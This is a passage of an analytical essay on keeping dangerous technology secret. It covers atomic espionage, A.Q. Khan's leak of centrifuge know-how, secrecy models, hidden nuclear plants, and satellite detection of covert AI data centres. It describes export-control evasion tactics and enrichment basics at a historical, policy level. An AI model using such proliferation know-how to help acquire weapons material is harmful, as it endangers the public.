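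Secrecy sometimes protected the spies. During the war, the FBI and Army intelligence identified Clarence Hiskey, a chemist on the project, as a Soviet source and watched his contact, a Soviet intelligence officer. Hiskey escaped prosecution for spying, according to Klehr and Haynes in *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*, because a trial would have drawn attention to the project and the evidence was weak. After the war, American codebreakers read wartime Soviet cables that exposed Fuchs and Hall. Fuchs confessed, and a British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison. Hall admitted nothing, and the government did not prosecute him because it would have had to reveal in court that it could read the cables.

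### Why they spied

Most of the atomic spies acted from conviction. Soviet officers trying to recruit physicists seldom offered money, because appeals to the good of the world worked better. Ord notes that some spies were disgusted even by offers to pay them for their time. Fuchs did accept money later, but told his courier that he took it to prove his loyalty.

Fuchs formed his politics in Germany in the early 1930s, when he left the Social Democrats for the Communists because he thought they had failed to oppose Hitler effectively. Hall told the Soviets that theirs was the only country that could be trusted with such a terrible weapon. Since other countries would have it anyway, he wanted the Soviet Union to keep up so that nobody could blackmail it at a peace conference. Hall's explanation comes from notes on the Soviet files. Spies have reason to present their motives as noble, but he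 gave this explanation when he volunteered, long before he had to defend himself in public.

The wartime alliance made spying easier to justify. Under the Lend-Lease programme, the United States was openly sending the Soviet Union vast quantities of goods and industrial information to help it fight Germany. Soviet officers called the stolen documents "Super Lend-Lease" and sent them from the same airfield as the aid. Communism also appealed to many intellectuals at the time. According to one former student, about 150 people at Cambridge in the 1930s belonged to communist cells.

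Excluding everyone with such sympathies would have deprived the project of many talented people, including its most important scientist. The penalties may also have discouraged people who only wanted money. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Gold received a 30-year sentence, and the United States executed Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, Greenglass's brother-in-law and sister, in 1953.

### How much time did the spies save?

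The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a copy of the American plutonium bomb. Historians agree that Soviet scientists would eventually have built a bomb without spies, but they disagree about when.

| Historian | Estimate of what espionage saved |
|---|---|
| David Holloway, *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) | Two or three years, since a bomb would otherwise have come in 1951 or 1952 |
| Richard Rhodes, *Dark Sun* (1995) | About two years |
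| Michael Gordin, *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009) | Much uncertainty, but possibly no time |
| John Earl Haynes | A large share of the time, cost and labour |

Rhodes's estimate depends mainly on plutonium. Spies told the Soviets about this route to the bomb in March 1943, 29 months before they would have learned about it from American publications in August 1945. But the Soviet programme had only about 20 scientists in 1943, so it probably could not use all of that time productively.

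Gordin points out that Soviet scientists did not trust the stolen documents and repeated many of the measurements and calculations. If checking a result took about as long as discovering it, the spies saved little time. It seems unlikely that checking took that long across the whole programme, because a team that knows the answer can skip the approaches that fail. Haynes says in the Nuclear Museum's *Manhattan Project Spies* that the Soviets avoided all of the Americans' blind alleys.

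The shortage of uranium complicates every estimate of how much time spying saved the Soviet Union. The country had little good ore, and according to Kurchatov, the uranium that its troops found in Germany brought forward its first plutonium-producing reactor by about a year. If a lack of material was holding up the programme, getting the design earlier would not have brought the test forward by the same amount. But spies also supplied information about producing the material, which could have shortened the wait.

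The spies therefore plausibly saved the Soviet programme one to three years, but historians cannot know how long it would have taken without them. Even if Gordin's low estimate is right, the spies had an important effect, because a government that is confident of success can commit money and plan its foreign policy around the weapon. Stalin refused to back a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but agreed in 1950, and some historians think having the bomb was one of his reasons.

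### Publishing some facts to protect the rest

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published the Smyth Report, a history of the project. The report covered the separation of uranium, the building of reactors and the production of plutonium, but did not mention implosion.

Groves had commissioned the report. He knew that once the war ended, the scientists would return to their universities and reporters would question thousands of former workers. If everything stayed secret, people would have to guess what they could safely discuss. Once the report was published, anyone could repeat what it contained, and Groves could threaten to prosecute people who revealed more. In the foreword, he warned readers not to ask for more information. OSTI's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports* traces this plan to early 1944, when officials concluded that releasing selected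 information would make the most sensitive parts easier to protect. Bernstein adds that Groves also wanted to account for the enormous sums he had spent.

Critics quickly said the report gave too much away. Ord thinks it was of relatively little use to the Soviets, because their spies had already told them most of it. Gordin sides more with the critics. In his account, Groves concentrated on the most technical secrets, but a rival could save a lot of time just by knowing the general outline of the American programme. The difference in readership helps reconcile the two views. A few senior scientists saw the spies' documents, but the Soviet Union could give the published report to the thousands of engineers and workers it was drafting into the programme.

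Scientists and contractors soon pressed Groves to release more information. He asked his scientific adviser, Richard Tolman, to propose rules, and Tolman's committee sorted the project's work into subjects to release immediately, release later or keep secret. Its members, who included Oppenheimer, doubted that hiding scientific information could help national security for long. Reviewers had declassified about 500 documents by the end of 1946, the year Congress made weapons information secret by law.

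The Smyth Report showed how difficult it was to separate what could be published from what had to stay secret. The first version contained a sentence about a problem that can interfere with running a reactor. Groves's staff had meant to keep the problem secret, so they removed the sentence before the second release. Within a few months, Soviet readers had compared the two versions sentence by sentence, noticed the missing sentence and realised that the problem was important.

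## How did uranium centrifuge technology escape from a joint European project?

In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took knowledge of the gas centrifuge home from the Netherlands. He had learned about it while working for a subcontractor of a civilian project that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands ran together. The Manhattan Project had given up on the centrifuge, but the machine later made enriching uranium far cheaper. Pakistan started with much less than the Soviet Union, which already had good physicists and its own bomb programme when its spies delivered the American designs.

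### Why a fuel plant can make bombs

A gas centrifuge is a hollow cylinder that spins a gas containing uranium very fast. The spinning pushes the slightly heavier uranium-238 towards the wall, so the gas nearer the middle contains slightly more uranium-235. One machine changes the mixture only a little, so operators connect many in a cascade, where each stage further enriches the gas from the previous one.

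Most power stations need uranium with roughly 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, and a bomb needs around 90 per cent, but a plant that makes fuel has already done most of the enrichment needed for a bomb. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. To reach 4 per cent, a plant has to remove about 825 of the other 993 atoms. To go from there to 90 per cent, it has to remove only about 167 more. This calculation is simplified because it ignores the uranium-235 lost in the waste.

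Centrifuges also hold so little gas that a fuel plant could start producing weapons material within days, according to *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008). A plant built to supply a single commercial reactor could make enough for dozens of bombs a year. International inspectors are supposed to discover misuse early enough for governments to respond, but a few days leaves little time for that.

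Other governments also cannot easily object to a country owning such a plant, because any country with reactors can say that it wants a secure supply of fuel. Buying enrichment abroad is usually cheaper, but Wood and colleagues calculate that even if a national plant charged three times the market price, nuclear electricity would cost less than 10 per cent more.

### A secret that started in the open

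The wartime centrifuges broke down too often to be useful. After the war Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner in the Soviet Union, helped develop a simple, reliable design. American intelligence officers found him after his release in 1956, and he agreed to repeat the work at the University of Virginia. The United States thus got the Soviet centrifuge through a man who had worked on it, much as Pakistan later got the European one.

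By 1960 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, was worried about its allies' work on gas centrifuges. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) includes a study in which the contractor Union Carbide concluded that a small secret centrifuge plant "would not be too difficult" to build. Yet the Netherlands and West Germany, which the commission thought had the world's most extensive centrifuge programme, both did their research openly. Brazil had already bought several centrifuges.

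The American government therefore pressed the Europeans to classify their newer work and control exports. John McCone, the commission's chairman, doubted that secrecy would hold but thought it "worth trying", according to a later release by the National Security Archive. A State Department adviser expected the Germans to resist, because their neighbours might suspect that a secret programme was for weapons.

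Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed the Treaty of Almelo in March 1970 to develop the centrifuge together, and in 1971 their industrial partners founded a joint company, URENCO, to sell enrichment (Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*). The treaty also covered the protection of information, but people in the industry had little experience of treating the centrifuge as a secret. As late as 2006, a Dutch economics minister, Laurens Jan Brinkhorst, excused some of what followed by saying the technology had not been secret until the early 1970s.

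### Khan's job

Khan was born in India in 1936, moved to Pakistan at about 16 and studied engineering in West Berlin, the Netherlands and Belgium. In May 1972 he joined FDO, a technical consultancy in Amsterdam. FDO belonged to Werkspoor, which worked for Ultra-Centrifuge Nederland, the Dutch partner in URENCO, according to David Albright's history of the affair (Simon & Schuster). Although Khan was three companies away from the joint venture, he was visiting its plant at Almelo within a week of starting, according to a Carnegie Endowment chronology (2005).

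The Dutch security check was very light. According to Time's *How another country is joining the nuclear club*, Khan filled in a questionnaire, writing that he planned to become a Dutch citizen soon. It is unclear how much the resulting clearance allowed him to see. *Part 1* (2021), the first post in a series on Khan, summarises a file from the British National Archives. According to one page of the file, he was cleared only for "restricted" material, a low level of classification, and worked on URENCO's secret documents because of a misunderstanding. According to another page, the Dutch had cleared him for "secret" material.

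The higher clearance alone should not have allowed Khan to work on the project. All three governments had to approve any worker from a fourth country through a joint committee, but nobody told the committee about him. A security officer later had to retire because of this omission.

Khan spent 16 days translating details of a German centrifuge that was to be built at Almelo. He also spent several days in a part of the site called the "brain box", and people saw him carrying a writing pad in the production area. FDO let him take documents home, where his wife helped translate them. The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how* describes a relaxed place, with a snack shop in the centrifuge building and workers without full clearance routinely passing through.

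British officials saw no reason to think that Khan had collected information for Pakistan before 1974. India tested a nuclear explosive in May of that year, and Wood and colleagues think the test prompted him to help his country. If they are right, even a thorough investigation in 1972 might have found nothing, because he had not yet decided to help Pakistan.

### The warnings

Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO, noticed that Khan was unusually interested in the centrifuge. Veerman said that Khan asked him in mid-1975 to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home and later offered him free trips to Pakistan.

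Accounts differ on how early Veerman gave a clear warning. The Ministerie van BZK's *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), a Dutch interior ministry memo, accepts that he telephoned FDO's parent company anonymously twice in 1975. He told a director's secretary that he suspected a foreign colleague, but the ministry could not establish whether he named Khan. He told the police in 1980 that he had also informed his superiors while Khan was still at FDO. The government's 1979 inquiry, however, dated his first warning to September 1976, nine months after Khan had left, when Veerman gave the company's directors a detailed account in front of a security service officer.

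FDO heard other concerns about Khan in 1975, and he lost access to the centrifuge work, but nobody arrested him. He went to Pakistan in December, supposedly on holiday, and did not return to his job.

Ruud Lubbers, the economics minister at the time and later prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch to let Khan go so it could follow him, according to Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request*. The justice minister in 2005 told parliament that he knew of no source supporting this. The criminal file on Khan has since disappeared, probably because an archive destroyed it under its normal rules, so the claim rests mainly on Lubbers's memory.

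In 1977 Veerman showed FDO's management a letter in which Khan asked him for photographs of classified items. He later told the security service that a director had wanted to burn the letter. That October FDO applied for permission to dismiss him, citing a lack of work, and he lost his job the following summer. In 1986 an ombudsman concluded that the dismissal was not directly connected with what he had told the security service. The Dutch whistleblowers' authority later found it plausible that his warnings had contributed to the dismissal. Both findings could be correct, because FDO may have resented his warnings to management regardless of what he told the security service.

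An Amsterdam court convicted Khan in his absence in November 1983. He won his appeal because the prosecutors had sent the summons to the wrong address. They did not prosecute him again because they could not reach him and expected only another conviction in his absence.

### What Khan took

Wood and colleagues write that Khan copied blueprints of centrifuges. Brinkhorst told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, in January 2006 that Khan probably took no blueprints, only contacts with URENCO's suppliers and knowledge of what they sold. Farah Karimi, an opposition member, replied that inspectors in Iran had found drawings said to be the same as those Khan had taken. The government had a reason to play the matter down. Kernenergie in Nederland's *Urenco/UCN Almelo* reports that the government's own secret inquiry concluded in 1979 that Khan had been able to copy a very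 advanced centrifuge. Pakistan's first two centrifuges were also based on early URENCO designs, so a good deal of design knowledge must have got out somehow.

Khan's supplier contacts may have been as useful as the drawings. A centrifuge needs precise parts made from special materials, and Khan knew which European firms could make them. When the Dutch government published its inquiry in 2005, it removed the names of suppliers and important components. Brinkhorst explained that together these names made a kind of shopping list, which he did not want to publish even for such an old machine.

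From Pakistan, Khan kept writing to people at URENCO and its contractors to ask for more information. Pakistan bought inverters, which regulate the electricity for motors, and more than 6,000 special steel tubes. The British file gives 6,200 tubes, but *The Khan Affair* (1980), by the US Embassy in The Hague, says the Dutch government's report to parliament gave 6,500. Khan visited the factory that made the tubes, and for several years he could still travel to the Netherlands.

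### How buyers get round export controls

Governments try to stop such purchases with export controls, often called supply-side controls because they restrict what sellers can supply without addressing buyers' motives. A firm needs a licence to export anything on an official list, and officials can refuse one. Countries that sell nuclear technology coordinate their rules in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which they formed after India's test. The European Union has had a regulation on dual-use goods since 1994.

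An export control list works best for goods with few other uses. But a buyer can order the parts of a centrifuge separately through front companies, with tubes from one country and inverters from another, so that each supplier sees only an industrial customer. Philips, for example, sold spare parts for cooling machines to a chemical company in Islamabad, assuming that the company would use them itself. The company appeared on a list of payments linked to Khan, but the suspicion that it was a front arose only much later.

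Buyers also choose parts that fall just below the control list's specifications. A "catch-all" rule lets officials require a licence for such unlisted parts, and refuse it, if they suspect the parts are meant for weapons. Brinkhorst told parliament that buyers now hardly tried to get advanced dual-use goods from the West. He could know only about attempts that had been noticed, but if he was right, the controls had made it much harder to buy from Western suppliers. He added that sensitive technology could still spread through other countries.

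Controls on goods do not cover what people know. A member of parliament asked why the Netherlands did not forbid the transfer of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction. Brinkhorst answered that a general ban would also cover useful research, including work on animal diseases, rockets for satellites and protective clothing. He added that knowledge was much harder to control than licensed goods.

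Penalties were light as well. Henk Slebos, a Dutch businessman, supplied his friend Khan's network for decades and said on television that he agreed with Pakistan having the bomb. In 2005 a court sentenced him to a year in prison, with eight months suspended, and a fine of €100,000.

### From customer to supplier

In the 1980s Khan began selling surplus goods, including old Pakistani centrifuge parts and blueprints. Iran received its first drawings and components in 1987. Khan also sold to Libya and dealt with North Korea. Iraq declined his offer because it feared a trap.

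By then Khan ran a private network with suppliers in several countries, and it could sell the same package repeatedly. The Soviet Union, by contrast, had no interest in passing the American designs its spies obtained to anyone who would pay. After the European partners lost their technology, they had no say in who else got it.

The network operated for well over a decade before it collapsed. In August 2002 an outside group revealed Iran's enrichment programme, which had been secret for more than 15 years. Inspectors later found traces of highly enriched uranium there, which suggested that Iran had used foreign equipment. Investigators traced the equipment to Khan. In October 2003 Western governments had a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya diverted, and Libya gave up its programme and sent most of the equipment to the United States. Khan confessed in February 2004. Pakistan's government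 dismissed him and put him under house arrest, which also kept American and international investigators from questioning him.

### How much was the partnership's fault?

In the British parliament in 1979, the Labour MP Tam Dalyell called the leak more devastating than those of Nunn May and Fuchs, and demanded to know why nobody had told Britain and Germany about it for four years (Hansard, 1979). Another MP, Ray Whitney, answered that URENCO had never employed Khan and that the Dutch authorities were to blame for the "truly lamentable affair".

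Whitney had a good case. A firm in a purely national project can also let a translator take secret papers home or ignore a worried photographer, and those failures came from Dutch firms and officials. The joint project even had a safeguard that a purely Dutch project would have lacked, because the partners had to approve foreigners from outside the three countries, but somebody did not use it.

But the partnership did affect which secrets Khan could reach. The papers he translated described a German machine, and a Dutch subcontractor might never have received them without the joint project. Germany now depended on security at FDO, an Amsterdam consultancy it did not supervise. Groves had faced the same problem when he accepted Britain's word about Fuchs. Subcontracting made supervision harder still, since the joint committee was unlikely to know much about each FDO employee. When Khan came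 under suspicion, the Netherlands was responsible for informing its partners, even though it had the most embarrassing information to share.

Negligence therefore explains most of how Khan gained access, though the partnership increased how much could be stolen. The British government seems to have reached a similar view. According to Hansard (1979), it first responded by monitoring the existing three-country rules more closely, and it stayed in the project.

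Another weakness, which fits neither category, was that Dutch officials assumed someone with a security clearance could see anything at that level. Clearances were designed to protect state secrets from hostile powers, not to test whether a person might help a friendly country get the bomb, and in the 1970s officials may not have thought of Pakistan as a country that wanted one.

### Would Pakistan have managed anyway?

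R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer who had advised the State Department on proliferation, thinks governments expect too much from controls on technology. Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that almost any state could now build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or controlled materials, because ordinary manufacturing has improved enormously since then.

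His evidence comes from the history of centrifuge work in twenty countries, formerly secret American and British studies, and interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources" (quoted in Nextgov's *Expert*, 2014). In one American example, a Union Carbide team of no more than 15 people started from the Soviet design that Zippe had reproduced, learned to make every component, and ran a working cascade within 15 months. The team could draw on American industry and knew that the design worked, so a poorer country starting from nothing should expect to take longer.

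A 1964 Union Carbide study sorted countries by how industrialised they were and estimated how soon they could build a centrifuge plant.

| Type of country | Without knowledge of American work | With some knowledge of it |
|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial, such as West Germany or Sweden | 8 years | 5 years |
| Intermediate, such as Israel or Brazil | About 9 years, with some imported equipment | About 7 years, with some imported equipment |
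| Non-industrial, such as Cuba or Egypt | Not possible alone | About 9 years, with foreign advisers and imported equipment |

By these figures, a leak would save an industrial or intermediate country two or three years, about the same as the usual estimates for the Soviet atomic spies. For the least developed countries, it could determine whether they got a plant at all. The estimates are rough. In 1960 the same company had estimated only five years for industrial countries, and all these figures reflect the manufacturing of that time. Kemp argues that many countries have since moved into a more industrialized category.

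When Iraq began its centrifuge programme in 1987, it relied on an old American design that anyone could read about. By early 1988 it was having trouble making the parts and running the test machines, according to exportcontrols.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*. Its leaders had realised early that they could not make the parts of a modern Western centrifuge accurately enough, and they planned to buy them abroad (exportcontrols.info's *Preventing Illegal Exports*). With help from several disaffected German engineers, Iraq then built a version of an old URENCO machine and tested it shortly before the Gulf War of 1991.

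Kemp accepts that Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed to build centrifuges on their own. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the hard part is running a research programme, and that domestic political and bureaucratic problems held both countries back. Iraq's engineers had also wanted quick results from a more demanding machine than the one Kemp has in mind. But controls might stop just such badly run states, and Kemp concedes that controls can make their internal problems worse.

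A country that has built a working centrifuge is also still far from having an enrichment plant. The American studies of 1960 described running large numbers of machines together as a separate and difficult problem, and we can't infer how many countries could solve it from the number that have built centrifuges.

Peter Jenkins, a former British diplomat, largely favours Kemp's view in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, but points out that American experts have debated since 1945 whether to restrict supply or influence demand. Kemp would put more effort into demand, by reducing the threats that make governments want a bomb and the prestige of having one. Most of the countries in his study never built nuclear weapons. Many of them valued their ties with the United States and other countries, and seemed content to know that they could build a bomb if they had to. Kemp admits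 that isolated countries such as North Korea are much harder to influence.

The evidence supports Kemp's claim that controls delay more than they prevent, at least for a country with competent engineers and a patient government. Controls are still worth keeping because a delay gives diplomacy time to work, though in Pakistan's case other governments largely wasted that time. The National Security Archive notes that the United States made only a half-hearted attempt to stop the programme because it had other Cold War priorities.

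### What remains after the plants are gone

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main enrichment plants, and Israel killed several of the country's nuclear scientists. Bombs can destroy centrifuges, the buildings that hold them and the factories that make new ones, but not every copy of a drawing. Iran had also been working on the centrifuge for almost forty years, so the knowledge was spread among many people. For instance, engineers who had once lost many machines to careless assembly would not have to rediscover the cause.

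Iran had shown earlier that a programme can survive an interruption well, though nobody had destroyed its equipment that time. It suspended enrichment in November 2003 during negotiations with European governments, began making centrifuges again in June 2004 and resumed enrichment in January 2006. By April it was testing its first complete cascade of 164 machines.

Rebuilding after an attack takes longer, because a country has to replace its tools, its materials and perhaps its most experienced managers. Export controls matter more at that stage, since they can slow the replacement of whatever the country can't make itself. Any enriched uranium that survives matters too, because a small plant could finish enriching it for a bomb.

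Libya's disarmament was more thorough, partly because Libya cooperated, but also because it had far less expertise to rebuild with once the equipment had gone to the United States. It had bought much of its programme from Khan and, according to Kemp, had never learned to run the research behind it.

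## Does a larger project become easier to detect and more attractive to spies?

A larger project is easier to detect because more people and bigger plants leave more traces. Spies have more reason to target a project when its secrets are more valuable, whatever its size. The Manhattan Project was both huge and valuable. A small laboratory with one crucial result would also be an attractive target, even though hardly anybody could detect it. Khan gained access to URENCO's centrifuge designs through a subcontractor, but his case doesn't show that big projects with many partners can't keep secrets.

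### How soon does someone talk?

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) presents a simple model of how long a group can keep a secret. Grimes built it to test conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the Moon landings, but it applies to any secret that one person could give away.

Suppose that each person has the same small chance *p* of exposing the secret in a year, by accident or on purpose. The chance that all *N* people keep it for a year is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one of them doesn't is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Grimes uses this as the average number of exposures a year. If exposures happen independently and at random, the chance that the secret has come out after *t* years is

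1 − exp(−*t*(1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*)).

Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets that insiders exposed. The first was PRISM, a US National Security Agency (NSA) internet surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed after about six years. The NSA had some 30,000 staff at the time. The others were the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left black men with syphilis untreated, and bad forensic work at the FBI. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. On that assumption, PRISM and Tuskegee each give a *p* of about 4 in a million, and the FBI case gives 245 in a million. He used the lowest figure to be generous to the secret-keepers.

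The table shows the chance of exposure within three years, which is about how long Groves ran the Manhattan Project before Hiroshima. The largest group is roughly the size of his workforce.

| People involved | *p* = 4 in a million | *p* = 245 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 1.2% | 48% |
| 129,000 | 70% | 95% |

A larger group is always worse at keeping a secret, but the columns differ so much that the manager of a 1,000-person project can't use the model to decide whether to worry.

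Five weeks later Grimes published a *Correction* (2016). The original formula holds only if the number of people involved stays the same. If it changes, the risk has to be added up over time. Some of the original graphs showed the chance of exposure eventually falling as the people involved died, which is impossible because an exposed secret can't become secret again. In the corrected version the chance only rises. The correction doesn't affect the table above. Grimes used the corrected form in a later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*.

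Even after the correction, Grimes's formula treats a yearly probability, which can't exceed 1, as if it were a rate, so it never gives more than a 63 per cent chance of exposure in the first year, however many people know the secret. If everyone acted independently, the chance would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*Nt*), which gives 79 per cent instead of 70 for the largest group. For the smaller groups at the lower *p*, the two formulas give almost the same results.

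### Exposure is not the same as theft

In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, the philosopher Kurtis Hagen (2022) says the model is no basis for dismissing conspiracy theories. He points out that Grimes could only study secrets that came out, and that leaving out the unknown number that stayed secret makes *p* too high. Grimes accepts that this is possible but thinks his other choices lower *p* by more. For example, he counted everyone at the NSA, although most of them probably knew nothing about PRISM. If only 1,000 people knew about it, *p* would be 30 times higher.

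The estimated risk depends heavily on who counts as being in on the secret. Compartmentalisation works in the model by reducing *N*. If only 5,000 of the Manhattan Project's workers knew enough to give it away, the chance of exposure in three years would fall from 70 per cent to 6. But that calculation understates the risk, because it takes a *p* that Grimes worked out for whole organisations and applies it only to the few people who knew. The low *p* suits a count of total staff, and only for an organisation that lets about as large a share of them into its secrets as the organisations Grimes studied.

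Hagen also rejects the assumption that one leak is enough to expose a secret project. In 2006 Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, alleged that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also disclosed relevant information. Little came of this until Snowden produced proof. The American public likewise learned almost nothing from Manhattan Project leaks before Hiroshima.

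The larger problem for anyone guarding dangerous technology, though, is that Grimes modelled exposure to the public. A foreign intelligence service can learn what it wants from one person and keep quiet about it, as the Soviet Union did with the plutonium bomb, without having to convince a newspaper. A rival can also raise the chance of this by recruiting, so the chance isn't fixed.

### Do rivals try harder when the prize is bigger?

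Soviet intelligence tried hard to learn about the atomic bomb. The importance of the work also made it harder to defend because, according to *Nuclear espionage and AI governance*, the Manhattan Project could not be choosy about talent.

But Germany and Japan had at least as much reason to want the bomb, and they apparently never found out that the project existed. They also had no equivalent of the scientists who wanted to help the Soviet Union. Rivals send spies after a valuable secret only if they suspect it exists, and the spies learn much only if someone inside will talk to them. A larger project is therefore easier to steal from as well as easier to detect, because rivals who know about it know where to recruit.

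The value of a secret also depends on who wants it. India's test of a nuclear explosive in 1974 made centrifuge designs far more valuable to Pakistan. Nothing had changed at URENCO, so the company's managers could hardly have noticed this by looking at their own plant.

A larger project also gives a thief more places to try. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a study of the security of American AI development, covers hardware and software suppliers, the electricity supply and staff as well as data centres. Expanding a project usually adds to all of these.

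These cases support the claim that valuable projects draw more spying, but they are too few and too different to show how quickly spying grows with the value of the secret.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union kept a very large biological weapons programme secret for a long time. In the early 1970s it signed a treaty banning such weapons and then set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially worked on medicines and vaccines and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments were suspicious, especially after anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. Foreign governments knew little about the programme's size until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected to Britain during a trip to France.

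Grimes's formula doesn't rule this out. For 30,000 people over 15 years, with his lowest *p*, it gives an 82 per cent chance of exposure, so roughly one such secret in five would last as long as Biopreparat did. But that *p* comes from American institutions. A Soviet scientist with doubts had no free press to go to and could seldom travel abroad, so the chance of exposure was probably lower.

Outsiders could learn little from Biopreparat's buildings either, because a factory that grows microbes for weapons looks much like one that grows them for vaccines, even in satellite photographs. A project's size helps outsiders detect it only if its facilities look different from civilian ones.

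### The record of hidden nuclear plants

Parts of a nuclear programme are easier to recognise. Making fissile material takes large plants or releases substances that instruments can detect, but a government can assemble the weapon itself in small laboratories. Inspectors have therefore long concentrated on the material, as Allison and Herzog (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*.

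Even so, the IAEA has a poor record of finding secret plants by itself. Its standard inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty were designed to check the sites that governments declared. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities while under these inspections, and that the inspections weren't enough to reveal them.

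| Hidden programme or site | How it came to light |
|---|---|
| Iraq's enrichment programme | Iraq lost the 1991 war, and the UN Security Council gave inspectors exceptional powers |
| Natanz, Iran (enrichment) | An Iranian opposition group announced it in 2002, though American intelligence may have told the IAEA first |
| Fordow, Iran (enrichment) | Iran declared it in 2009, reportedly after learning that Western intelligence had found it |
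| Syria's reactor | Israel bombed it in 2007, and Western intelligence agencies then told the IAEA what it was |

Baker looked at the four states where the IAEA investigated undeclared facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the agency acted mainly or entirely on tips from national intelligence services, and in Iraq it used powers it gained after the country's military defeat. Its ordinary procedures did not start the search in any of the four, but they were more useful once a search had begun. For instance, when inspectors asked Syria about some suspicious material, officials replied that it was for radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration.

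How long a project stayed secret depended a good deal on how visible it was. Iran hid its centrifuge research for more than 15 years, but its plants at Natanz and Fordow both became known within about three years of the start of construction, before either had enriched any uranium. Syria's reactor stayed secret for about six years, partly because its builders disguised the outside.

Nobody can calculate what share of secret nuclear plants have been discovered, because nobody knows how many remain hidden. Baker gives some reasons to think that few do. A government that builds a bomb to deter its enemies usually wants them to know about it, and new leaders sometimes reveal what their predecessors did. As far as anyone knows, every weapons programme that used secret sites to get round the standard inspections was either discovered or abandoned before it produced a bomb. But discovering a programme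 doesn't guarantee that anyone will stop it. Inspectors found early on that North Korea had processed more plutonium than it admitted, and it later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons anyway.

After the failure in Iraq, the IAEA negotiated the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit sites that a state has not declared. Baker knows of no state that has tried to build a secret enrichment plant or similar facility while bound by the protocol. This may be because the protocol deters cheating, but it also means the protocol has hardly been tested. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with the protocol had undeclared nuclear material or activities.

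Allison and Herzog doubt that detection will stay ahead of concealment. Governments have tended to improve detection in bursts after a crisis, as they did after Iraq and after the discovery of Khan's network. Tools that could help someone hide a programme, such as 3D printing and AI, improve steadily because companies can sell them for other purposes. Allison and Herzog model this by giving detection a starting score of 50 and concealment 20, then letting both change over time. The difference in pace is plausible without these scores, but they are illustrative rather than measured, so the model can't predict when concealment might overtake detection.

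### What a satellite can see of an AI project

A government that wanted to train a powerful AI model in secret would have to hide many chips, the electricity to run them and the equipment to cool them. The research organisation Epoch AI keeps a public database of the largest AI data centres, and outsiders can follow many of these sites as they are built. But most of the owners aren't trying to hide their sites, so this is weak evidence that outsiders could detect a site that was being hidden.

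*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) examines how small a site has to be before outsiders would fail to notice it. It measures a site's size by the number of H100s, an AI chip Nvidia introduced in 2022, or equivalent chips that it holds. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts and fit into a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. Removing that much heat usually takes a row of tall cooling towers. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have even one cooling tower, so a row of them beside a small building is conspicuous.

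At a tenth of that size, a site doesn't need the towers, only the sort of cooling equipment that hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have. At a hundredth, it fits into a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. A program that the researcher Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres in images found every one above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that. Four is a very small sample, but the result fits the reasoning about cooling.

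Whether a small site matters depends on how much computing a dangerous model needs. Four published proposals for international agreements would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 calculations. The table shows how long each site would take to reach those limits, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, about 40 per cent of its rated speed.

| H100s | Power | What shows from outside | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^27 |
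|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers beside a small building | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling like a hospital's | 1 month | 10 months | 80 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A container with air conditioning | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |

Satellites would thus be quite good at enforcing the loosest limit, since breaking it within a year would require a site far above 10 megawatts. They would be nearly useless for enforcing the strictest limit, which a building resembling a small hospital could exceed in a month.

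The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single public analysis, which shows that outsiders can detect sites of that size. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. An owner who tries hard to conceal a site might be able to hide a larger one, though how much larger is very uncertain.

### Power, suppliers and the sea floor

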